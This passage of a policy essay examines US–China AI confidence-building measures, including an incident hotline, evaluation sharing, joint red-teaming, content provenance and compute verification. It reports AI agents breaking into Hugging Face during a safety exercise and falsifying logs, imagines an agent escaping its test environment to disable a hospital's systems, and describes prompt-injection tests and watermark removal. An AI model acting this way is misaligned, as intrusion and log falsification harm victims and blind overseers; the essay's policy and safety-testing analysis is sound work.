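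The evidence does not show which explanation is right, since both came from outside observers soon after the event, not from anyone who took part in the decision. An earlier case suggests a third. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In both cases Americans were calling a government whose property they had just destroyed, so the silence may have been a protest. This is also a guess, but it is the most worrying explanation for AI, because an accident hotline is meant for situations in which one side has harmed the other and wants to explain.

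Analysts also differ on how much trust a hotline needs. Shoker and colleagues think it may work only if both parties see the risks similarly and believe that CBMs make escalation less likely. Sun argues that the two governments don't need strategic trust and only have to recognize certain shared weaknesses. The Cold War partly supports both views. Washington and Moscow did not trust each other in 1963, but each feared an accidental nuclear war and knew that the other did. It is less clear that the American and Chinese governments fear the same AI accidents.

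The two countries had also tried a cyber hotline before. emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) reproduces the White House's description of a 2015 agreement under which each government would answer the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had replied, and the hotline was for problems that came up in the process. Geller's *U.S. and China establish cyber working group with Cold War-esque 'hotline'* reports that the officials would come from law enforcement and intelligence. The regular meetings are sensible because an official who ignored a call would have to account for it within months.

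### The US–China channel of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents joined the break-in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to cover their tracks. Australia afterwards attributed an intrusion into one of its official health data portals to an OpenAI agent.

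After meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The presidents had already discussed the dialogue in May, which suggests that the intrusions had more to do with the notification system than with the dialogue.

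Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger for a notification would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche thought it unclear how, if such an intrusion involved the two powers, either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". He called a hotline a step in the right direction.

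Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House's summary, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. It described the dialogue as established, but the channel only as something the two countries had agreed to establish. *Urgent* (2026), a short item from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same substance in different words. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence".

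The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI fault caused a Chinese military drone to malfunction near an American ship, it is not obvious whether an officer should use the AI channel or the military one.

The agreement did not specify most of the steps in the table above. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what notice each side would give. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

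Triolo thinks that before the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other about serious incidents, each would need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report them. The governments would probably also need technical staff for this, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

His order makes sense because a government cannot pass on what companies have not told it, and the companies may not know either. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were the likely cause, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had a week to draw its own conclusions. A reporting duty would not have sped up OpenAI's investigation, but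 it would have given Washington the answer as soon as OpenAI had it.

The duty to report would have to exist in both countries. If only American or only Chinese companies had to report, their country would send most of the notifications and look more dangerous, which would soon give its officials a reason to report less. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks a notification system is easily within reach but doubts that the two governments will use it effectively. He also names the absence of private companies as a gap.

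The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a November 10 speech in which Bessent said the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models.

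Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times found no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The next day, Bessent counted an agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions among the trip's main achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In these reports, neither Xi nor Bessent said what would trigger use of the channel, which offices would be at each end or when it would open. The two presidents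 expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A worked example: the hospital

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the two governments would probably concentrate on incidents that injure people or do great economic damage. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. In one hypothetical case, an agent that a California company is testing on computer-security tasks might escape its test environment, reach the network of a hospital in Chengdu and disable its patient records system, forcing surgeons to postpone operations and ambulances to go elsewhere.

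The hospital's technicians are the first to notice the intrusion. They can see that it comes from rented servers in the United States, but they can't tell whether a criminal, a spy agency or a machine is behind it. The company may have noticed nothing, so Beijing will probably send the first message, asking Washington about the intrusion.

The hospital failure endangers patients, so it qualifies under Chan's description. It probably doesn't need a call between presidents yet. Sisson would have the leaders in contact quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, and one hospital likely falls short of that. The assessment would be different if ten hospitals failed in an hour.

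**Sender.** The American duty officer has to find out whose agent it is. If companies must report escapes, the answer may already be on file. Otherwise the officer has to call companies while the hospital waits, and can tell Beijing only that the government is looking into it.

Once the officer knows about the incident, a useful message would identify which company's agent entered the network and when, which addresses and stolen passwords it used, and what the test had asked it to do. It would also explain how to lock the agent out, state whether the company had stopped it, and name an engineer who could answer questions. It could include a request that Beijing not retaliate while the two sides worked to resolve it. None of this requires the company to reveal how it trained the model.

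In Beijing, the message has to quickly reach both the technicians who can use the addresses and passwords and the officials who might otherwise order a response. Afterwards, the company would investigate, and its findings would go into the routine exchange of incident reports so that other laboratories could check their own test environments.

The Chinese side can check the technical details by having the hospital block the addresses. If the intruder then disappears, the details were probably right. The claim that the company has stopped the agent is harder to confirm, because a copy that has not yet attacked anything may still be running somewhere. The most important claim is that nobody ordered the attack, and the message cannot prove it, because an American agency that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same words.

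A little probability theory makes the problem clearer. Let *p* be how likely the Chinese government thinks an accident is before any message arrives. After a real accident, the Americans will certainly say that it was one. After a deliberate attack, they might say the same with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, once the message has arrived, the chance of an accident is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

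Suppose that *p* is 50 percent. If a deliberate attacker would always claim an accident, *q* is 1, and the call leaves the chance of an accident at 50 percent. Now suppose that the message comes with something an attacker would seldom give up, such as every password the agent had stolen and a tool that locks the agent out. If only one attacker in five would give these up, *q* is 0.2, and the chance of an accident rises to about 83 percent. The figures are invented, but they show that the help attached to the message is more persuasive than the explanation.

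Incident sharing affects the other number, Beijing's initial estimate of the chance that the incident was an accident. If American companies had been reporting escapes and near misses for two years, Beijing would already know that such accidents happen and might start at 80 percent. A bare denial would leave the estimate there, while a denial with the passwords and the tool attached would raise it to about 95. The strongest argument for setting up both measures together is that routine reports make an urgent call more believable. However, once accidents are known to be common, "it was an accident" also becomes a better excuse for an attacker, and more attackers may try to make it convincing.

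The Americans could go further and let Chinese specialists read the company's logs of the test. But Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and few companies would want a rival government reading their records. Even then, the logs might be unreliable. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face did falsify logs, as Reuters reported, a company could hand over a false record without knowing it.

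## Evaluation sharing, joint red-teaming and content provenance

Hotlines and incident reports are used after something has gone wrong. The other measures from the 2023 workshop apply earlier. Governments and laboratories would share how they test AI models, jointly test some of them, and mark the media their models produce. Like routine incident reports, these exchanges could also make a later hotline call more believable.

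### What each measure passes on

Shoker and colleagues compare system cards with the documentation that makers of aircraft and medicines produce. Readers of a system card learn what a model can do without getting access to the model or to the research details a competitor would need to rebuild it.

For military systems, Shoker and colleagues would add a section on how operators might rely on the system too much, which could help outsiders interpret strange behavior after an accident. Their example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use in Libya as a deployment of a lethal autonomous weapon, a description that caused considerable controversy among specialists. A document stating what the drone could do without an operator might have narrowed the dispute. One obstacle is that developers post many of their cards on GitHub, a code-sharing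 site where few policymakers look, and write them in language that outsiders find hard to follow.

Publishing testing procedures reveals less than publishing system cards. If a defense ministry publishes only its procedures, as Horowitz and Scharre proposed, its rivals learn the standard but not which weapons meet it.

A test set is a collection of questions or tasks with rules for judging the answers. Shoker and colleagues mainly want laboratories to share refusal data, meaning requests that a model should decline, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. Two laboratories with the same set can compare how reliably their models decline, and a small laboratory can test for dangers even if it cannot afford to hire experts to find them. Laboratories can share test sets without sharing their models or scores, but doing so reveals which dangers they worry about, and a rival might treat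 the set as a guide to what models can nearly do.

Joint red-teaming requires more openness, because the visitors need a model to attack. Shoker and colleagues mention two precedents. The DefCon hacker conference held a public red-teaming event in 2023 with models from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by NATO's cyber-defense center, brought together more than 2,000 specialists from 32 countries in 2022. Red-teaming a language model takes less training than attacking a computer network, because it mostly involves finding out what the model can do rather than looking for weak points. Officials with little background in machine learning could therefore take part and see the risks for themselves.

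Table-top exercises don't require an AI model. Officials from both sides talk through an invented accident and learn how the others would respond, whom they would call and what they would misunderstand. The imaginary hospital in Chengdu would be a reasonable scenario. Rivals could hold these exercises through unofficial talks between academics and former officials, and Shoker and colleagues suggest UNIDIR as a host for exercises linked to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They also warn that where trust is low, even a simulation can be hard to organize.

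### Sharing safety work without performance research

States dislike revealing what their technology can do, and they are even less willing to limit it when their rivals may not. Shoker and colleagues still think cooperation is possible, because they regard safety and performance as separate lines of research. For example, a model's ability to produce information about nuclear physics is a capability, and its refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safeguard. Developers can improve the capability with little change to the safeguard. On this argument, laboratories can share work on safeguards without revealing the methods that make their models more powerful. Commercial laboratories already publish some of their evaluations and provenance research, so they evidently don't consider all of it a trade secret.

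*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation. Both governments wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough that the Americans could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

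The argument about AI is weaker than this precedent. Shoker and colleagues show that performance can improve without safety, but it does not follow that safety research has no effect on performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the counterexample of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. This makes models both safer and better at their tasks. Shoker and colleagues themselves cite the technique as one reason public models are generally safer than the base models behind them. A laboratory that shared a better version of it with a rival would be sharing both benefits.

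Sharing evaluations raises a different problem, because a government that hands over its testing methods may help a rival get more out of the rival's own models. Testers who want to know whether a model can do something dangerous have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques for doing so, known as elicitation, also work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues point to the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks and which developers have since built into some reasoning models. A scored test of a dangerous ability could also help anyone trying to build a model with that ability measure their progress.

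Legal restrictions also affect weapons-related tests. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict sharing information about listed military and dual-use technologies with foreigners. According to Shoker and colleagues, many laboratories avoid this problem by red-teaming only with information that the rules do not control. This makes their test sets easier to share but less informative. A model could refuse every question in such a set and still help with the controlled knowledge that governments fear most.

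Shoker and colleagues still see value in sharing these sets, because public information can be hard to find and a model that gathers it saves a would-be attacker time. They recommend starting early, because sharing will become riskier if models begin to discover new toxic compounds. They concede that refusals protect only against dangers people have already thought of.

System cards have a different weakness, which is that outsiders can seldom check them. Shoker and colleagues note that the cards often describe the base model, before the developer refines it for the public. Suppose a card reports that the base model could explain how to make a toxin and that the public version refuses. An outsider can test the public version, but must take the claim about the base model, which a foreign government would care about more, on trust unless the developer has released that model too. A rival might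 exaggerate its model's abilities to impress other states, or understate them to avoid alarm. Shoker and colleagues therefore want developers to back up their cards with joint red-teaming.

### Joint testing by the institutes

Governments have tried joint testing since 2024, but mostly with friendly partners. Several have set up public AI safety or security institutes to test advanced models, and ten of these institutes belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise in November 2024, and two larger exercises followed.

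The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the work, which Singapore led with institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes translated 699 English prompts from published test sets into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards. Singapore ran them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and native speakers then judged them again.

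Safeguards in the other languages tended to lag slightly behind English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. They were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes warned the user about a harmful request and then partly fulfilled it. The human judges also noticed that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would seem impolite. A tester who doesn't speak Japanese might easily miss a polite refusal, which is one reason for countries to test together.

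The third exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of private information and one led by the UK on cybersecurity. In Singapore's strand, two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for actions such as sending money or reading files. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were harmless requests involving a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's data to a stranger.

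The larger agent passed about 46 percent of its tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. The best results in the second exercise, which tested conversation, had been around 99 percent. Seah and colleagues caution that the two exercises used different models and topics, but think the gap probably shows that agents are harder to make safe.

An agent failed a task if it carried out a harmful order, refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to complete about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. A foreign official could therefore easily misread a pass rate of 46 percent as meaning that the agent did harm in the other 54 percent. The French institute found a single overall pass rate extremely hard to interpret and recommended separate rates for each type of task.

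The Canadian institute found a related problem in Farsi. Both agents scored better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but only because they were worse at carrying them out. The institute expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A government that shared only the scores would give others reassurance that might not hold for the next model.

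The samples are also small. For an agent that passes 46 percent of 156 tasks, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about four percentage points, so chance could move the result by eight points either way. If Washington and Beijing ran the same test on the same model and got 46 and 52 percent, the gap would not give either side grounds to accuse the other of cheating.

Using a model as judge saves labor but adds errors. In the agent exercise, the two judge models disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The judge models were usually too lenient and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

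The British strand showed how testers can underestimate a model by accident. The agents tried to solve hacking puzzles inside simulated computers, and they ran into faults in those computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. A government that shared such results honestly might still mislead its rival into thinking a model was less dangerous than it was. Both exercises are most useful for findings of this kind. Seah and colleagues write that the main aim was to learn how to test agents, rather than to study the results or the models' abilities.

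The exercises show less about confidence-building between rivals. The US institute, which had helped to lead the pilot, was not among the participants in the other two, and China's government does not belong to the network. The institutes also shared very little secret information, as the prompts and tasks came mostly from public test sets and the institutes did not reveal which model had achieved which score. The American and British institutes went further in December 2024, when they reported on a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1, but the two countries are close allies.

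Who runs the model also matters. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the roles of all ten institutes in the three exercises and found that the leaders always ran the tests and built the tools for analyzing them. Kenya wrote, translated and annotated ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, and Canada is a rich country, so money does not explain the difference. Adan and colleagues caution that the documents may omit some of the work, and that an institute may have chosen its role.

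Adan and colleagues are concerned with whether this division of labor is fair, which is the only issue among friendly countries. Between rivals, it would also determine whether the exercise builds any confidence. An institute that annotates transcripts can judge whether the answers are harmful, but it has to trust the lead institute that the answers came from the model in question and that nobody left out the worst ones. Japan and Australia did have a way to check, because they ran the second exercise's Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves. They used slightly different computing setups to see whether the results would change.

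### Which work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, consider four dangers of rivals cooperating on technical safety. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or create an opening for sabotage. The researchers assess four kinds of work for these dangers.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can more easily cooperate on researching ways to verify claims about AI and on writing shared protocols. A protocol mostly codifies what everyone already knows, such as how a company should decide whether a model is too risky to release, so the parties give away little by agreeing on it. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, but don't think governments should avoid them. Evaluations have the elicitation problem, and a test of a model's hacking skills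 may reveal what a country knows about attack and defense. Joint testing may also require giving foreigners special access to models and equipment, which they could misuse.

Bucknall and colleagues, however, see little danger in jointly writing test sets or in testing whether models produce false or biased answers. General software for running tests is also fairly safe to share, and they cite the British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both of which the network used in its pilot. Researchers have also built early versions of secure test environments that let the owner of a test set keep it private. Of everything on the 2023 list, rivals are therefore most likely to start with exchanging procedures and harmless test sets, where the argument that safety work can be shared separately is strongest.

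The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected in November 2026 may be an example of this. It would cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times. That could mean protocols, such as which tests a laboratory should run and who must approve a release, or methods for finding the worst a model can do, which Bucknall and colleagues would put in the harder category. American officials would probably be comfortable sharing protocols but very cautious about sharing these methods.

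Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump has more leeway to approve AI talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. That is plausible, but the leading country also has more to lose when the two sides compare methods. Joint red-teaming would be especially awkward after American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, because both red-teaming and copying involve sending a model many prompts and recording its answers. By late November there was no public sign that the two governments had exchanged testing practices.

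### Content provenance

Content provenance concerns the media that models produce more than the testing of models. The workshop's participants had in mind forgeries like the 2022 video in which President Zelenskyy appeared to order a surrender. They also expected more elaborate forgeries, in which someone releases a series of fake images and videos between real events until the false history looks believable. The measure was also popular at the time. Marking AI-made images and sound featured prominently in the pledges that AI companies had just made to the White House, and 78 percent of American adults in a Vox Media survey wanted clear disclosure of AI-generated media.

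One of the two main techniques is signed metadata, a record attached to a file that can show where the file came from, which AI model made it, if any, and how people have edited it since. Software computes a fingerprint of the file and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can confirm who signed it, and if somebody alters the file afterwards, its fingerprint no longer matches the recorded one. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a widely known standard for such records.

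The other technique is the watermark, a pattern hidden in the content itself. In one simple scheme for text, the software secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each word and nudges the model toward the favored half. An ordinary 200-word text will contain about 100 favored words, give or take seven. A marked text might contain 140, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so a detector that knows the pattern can identify it.

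Paraphrasing easily defeats this scheme. If someone replaces two-thirds of the words, about 67 of the originals remain, 47 of them favored. About half of the 133 new words will also be favored by chance, which brings the total down to about 113. An unmarked text could plausibly contain that many. Image watermarks have similar weaknesses, and ordinary JPEG compression can remove some of them. Forgers can also work out a watermark's pattern and add it to authentic material. A government could then put an AI mark on a genuine photograph of an atrocity and dismiss it as a fake.

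Signing metadata makes it much harder to forge, but it is very easy to lose, since a screenshot of a signed picture carries no signature. A missing signature is weak evidence that a file is fake as long as most genuine files are also unsigned.

Both techniques depend on the maker's cooperation. A state that wants to deceive its rival can run a model that adds no marks, and whoever faked the Zelenskyy video would have been unlikely to label it. Shoker and colleagues foresee that small developers may lack the money for marking and that larger ones may worry about putting off customers. They also point out that states often choose a technology because nobody can trace its use to them.

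The measure is more useful for proving that something is real. Shoker and colleagues suggest that a state could commit, even on its own, to using provenance tools in its diplomacy and security work. If Ukraine's government had signed all its presidential videos, and soldiers had known where to check them, an unsigned order to surrender would have looked suspicious. This does not require the forger's cooperation. In practice, though, a soldier would probably see a compressed copy without its signature in a messaging app, so he would also need an official channel to consult.

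By 2025, content provenance had begun to move from diplomacy into law. Bucknall and colleagues still list it as a topic rivals could research together, but they classify it under verification and note that watermarks have gained ground as a possible legal requirement, citing the EU's AI Act. That law requires companies to mark AI-generated output in a form that machines can detect. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require both visible labels and hidden markers in a file's metadata. The US and Chinese governments described their 2026 agreements as covering incidents and an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and did not mention labeling.

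Unlike a voluntary promise between states, domestic rules let a regulator punish companies that ignore them. But they do little for the original purpose of the confidence-building measure they replaced. The EU's law protects the public from deception by businesses and exempts systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes, so it gives a foreign ministry little protection against an intelligence service that forges a president's speech.

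### Cost, secrecy and checking

A government deciding among these measures would want to know what burden each places on the sharer, which secrets it exposes and whether the receiver can check what it gets. The answers below are judgments and depend on the case.

| Measure | Cost to the sharer | Secrets exposed | Can the receiver check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Low: much of the testing happens anyway | Few: abilities in outline | Partly: the public model, seldom the base model |
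| Testing procedures | Low | Very few | Only by watching the tests |
| Test sets and refusal data | Moderate: experts must write them | Some: elicitation methods, the sharer's worries, possibly weapons knowledge | Yes for the set, no for the scores that the sharer reports |
| Joint red-teaming or testing | High: staff, computing power, access to a model | Few for a public model, many for an unreleased one | Largely, if the receiver runs the model |
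| Table-top exercise | Low: officials' time | Emergency procedures | Hardly: people can play a part |
| Signed metadata | Moderate: software and careful handling of keys | Almost none | Yes for signed files, no for the rest |
| Watermark | Moderate: software, perhaps some customers | Few, though a public detector can help forgers | Partly: removal and forgery are both possible |

Most of the measures that take few resources and reveal little are also ones the receiver cannot check, which is a problem for a practice meant to supply credible evidence. Joint testing is easier to check, but it takes a lot of resources and can reveal sensitive information when the model is unreleased.

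Signed metadata are an exception, although they can confirm only what the signer wants confirmed. Models that anyone can download offer another way around the problem. DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories publish many of their models this way, as do some American companies. American and Chinese institutes could each download the same models, run the same harmless test set on their own computers and compare results. Neither side could substitute a doctored model or hold back the worst answers without the other noticing, and neither would need access to anything secret. The arrangement would not cover the laboratories' most capable closed models, including those whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

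## How compute declarations, training limits and verification would work

When two institutes test the same downloadable model, neither learns anything about the models that companies in the other country are still training. Compute declarations, verification and limits on development would cover the training stage, but the early catalogs include none of them. All three depend on counting chips, and large training runs use thousands of them for weeks or months.

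### How many chips a run needs

The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for checking rules on training, uses this figure. A training run achieves only a share of that speed, called utilization, because chips lose time waiting for data from one another. If utilization is 35 percent, one chip performs 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 2.7 × 10^21, operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 36,700 chips to finish in 90 days. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the number of chips.

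| Assumption changed | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None (10^26 FLOP, 10^15 a second, 35 percent, 90 days) | 36,700 |
| 30 days | 110,000 |
| 180 days | 18,400 |
| 740 days | 4,500 |
| Utilization of 20 percent | 64,300 |
| Utilization of 50 percent | 25,700 |
| Chips three times as fast | 12,200 |
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 |
| Threshold of 10^27 FLOP | 367,000 |

The effects of these changes multiply. A developer using chips three times as fast at 50 percent utilization for 180 days would need only about 430 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP. Measured chip speed also depends on the number format. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit numbers, so governments would have to agree on a format before declaring capacity. Otherwise, two governments with identical chips could honestly declare capacities that differ by a factor of two.

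The figure of 740 days comes from Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* A very long training run normally makes no sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better software and more money will overtake it. A formula by Sevilla and colleagues puts the longest sensible run at one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of those three factors, which is about four and a half months at present rates. Rahman assumes a strict treaty that greatly slows progress, which raises the limit to about two years. A treaty that worked would therefore make it worthwhile to cheat by training slowly on few chips, and negotiators should allow for this when they convert a FLOP threshold into a number of chips.

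### What a declaration would contain

A government could declare the chips in its territory, the data centers that hold them, and training runs above an agreed size.

A declared chip count lets a rival estimate the maximum speed at which a country could train a model, but not whether it is doing so. If a country declares 100,000 H100-class chips, its rival can calculate that they would need about 33 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at the same 35 percent utilization. The declaration becomes much easier to check if it includes serial numbers, which manufacturers often burn into the chips.

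With a list of data centers, a rival's analysts know where to look in satellite pictures, and any large site they find that isn't on the list would be evidence of cheating. Spies and saboteurs could also use the list to choose targets, so governments may prefer to give only a region, or to hand the exact addresses to a third party.

Notice of individual training runs would be the nearest equivalent of the Stockholm rule on military exercises, with size measured in FLOP instead of troops. A notice could give the run's planned size, dates, site and developer. Shavit mentions reports on large runs as a possible confidence-building measure between competitors. They would not show what the model is for, but they would help a rival interpret what it sees. For example, a company buying 40,000 chips looks less threatening if it has announced the run in advance.

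Companies would normally report to their own government, which would pass the figures to the other government or to a joint body. A government that fears giving away too much could combine each entry with a random number, compute a digital fingerprint of the result, and give the other government only the fingerprints. If an inspector later asks about an entry, the government would reveal it along with its random number, and the inspector would check that they produce the same fingerprint.

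Declarations of chips and of runs are more useful together, because they allow what Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. A data center records what its chips did, lets the other side check the record, and then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. For example, a site with 20,000 chips can perform about 5.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If inspectors have confirmed 80 percent of these, about 1.1 × 10^25 remain. The site cannot have hidden a run of 10^26 operations, but it could just about have hidden one of 10^25. Inspectors have to confirm more of the record when the threshold for forbidden runs is lower.

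### Domestic reporting rules

Governments would depend on their companies for these figures, as they would for incident reports. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to disclose their cybersecurity and risk-management practices. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

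Rahman describes two laws that use similar thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish safety information and report incidents, and they may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. Violations can cost them up to $1 million.

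Whether a threshold is set at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP determines which models it covers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5. If that estimate includes all the compute the laws count, the model would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 but not the Californian one of 10^26. DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10^24 for its V3 model, which is below both. If Washington and Beijing agreed to notify each other only about models above 10^26, they might not learn of some of the models that worry them most.

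These laws still matter for diplomacy because companies have to measure their training runs to comply, and a government could later ask for the same numbers. But a report to California does not automatically reach the State Department, so an exchange with China would need a federal reporting requirement, or at least an arrangement with the companies.

### Four kinds of limit on development

Under **a cap on each run**, the parties agree that nobody will train a model with more than a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by international agreement. Four of them specify a ban, with thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions used above, reaching those thresholds would take between about 370 and 367,000 chips. Two of the four also cap processing speed at 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second,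 which equals 10,000 or 100,000 H100s at full speed. A speed cap is easier to check because inspectors need only count the chips connected to one another, while checking the size of a run also requires knowing how long the chips worked on it.

The parties could cap growth in training compute by letting the ceiling rise at an agreed pace. If compute for the largest runs doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Under a rule that allows one doubling a year, the same growth takes about 40 months. A growth cap restricts companies less than a ban, so it may be easier to accept, but the parties must agree on a starting point, which requires honest declarations of the size of existing runs. It would also lock in the competitors' ranking, and the country that is behind would probably object. Two of the eight proposals would act earlier in the supply chain by capping chip production.

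In a **pause**, the parties stop training more capable models for a time, usually while safety research continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a verified pause, finds that a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. In its example, one country is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day, so the leader would have about a year to discover the breach and respond.

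But chips keep accumulating during the pause, even if nobody uses them to train better models. Two years into the pause, the same cheater would catch up in 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, the parties need more monitoring to deter a breach, and eventually monitoring costs more than either party gains from the agreement. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds for 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, voluntary cooperation cannot start.

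Gan tests the idea against Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, after each side has declared its compute and let inspectors audit its data centers. That five-year pause is nearly twice as long as the 31.8 months. The numbers are illustrative assumptions rather than estimates of what either country can do, but the mechanism seems sound. It is also a reason to combine a pause with a cap on new chips, because in the model the growth of the chip stock shortens the time to respond.

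**A ban on a named capability.** The parties could forbid models that can do a particular thing, such as break into computer networks without human help. Shavit's example limits a model's score on an agreed test if it has had more than a set amount of training in writing code. This type of rule is closest to what governments fear, but a developer can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do from the size of its training run, so it may break the ban before it knows. Tests at intervals during training would reduce the risk, but inspectors would need to know that they are testing the real model and that the test brings out everything it can do. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was still too young for this, even if engineers solved the security problems.

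In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution that inspectors may prove a run stayed under a limit, but the limit itself may be the wrong one for the danger in question. This caution applies to all four.

### Checking the chips that a country declares

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country described its declared computing accurately and that it did no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centers.

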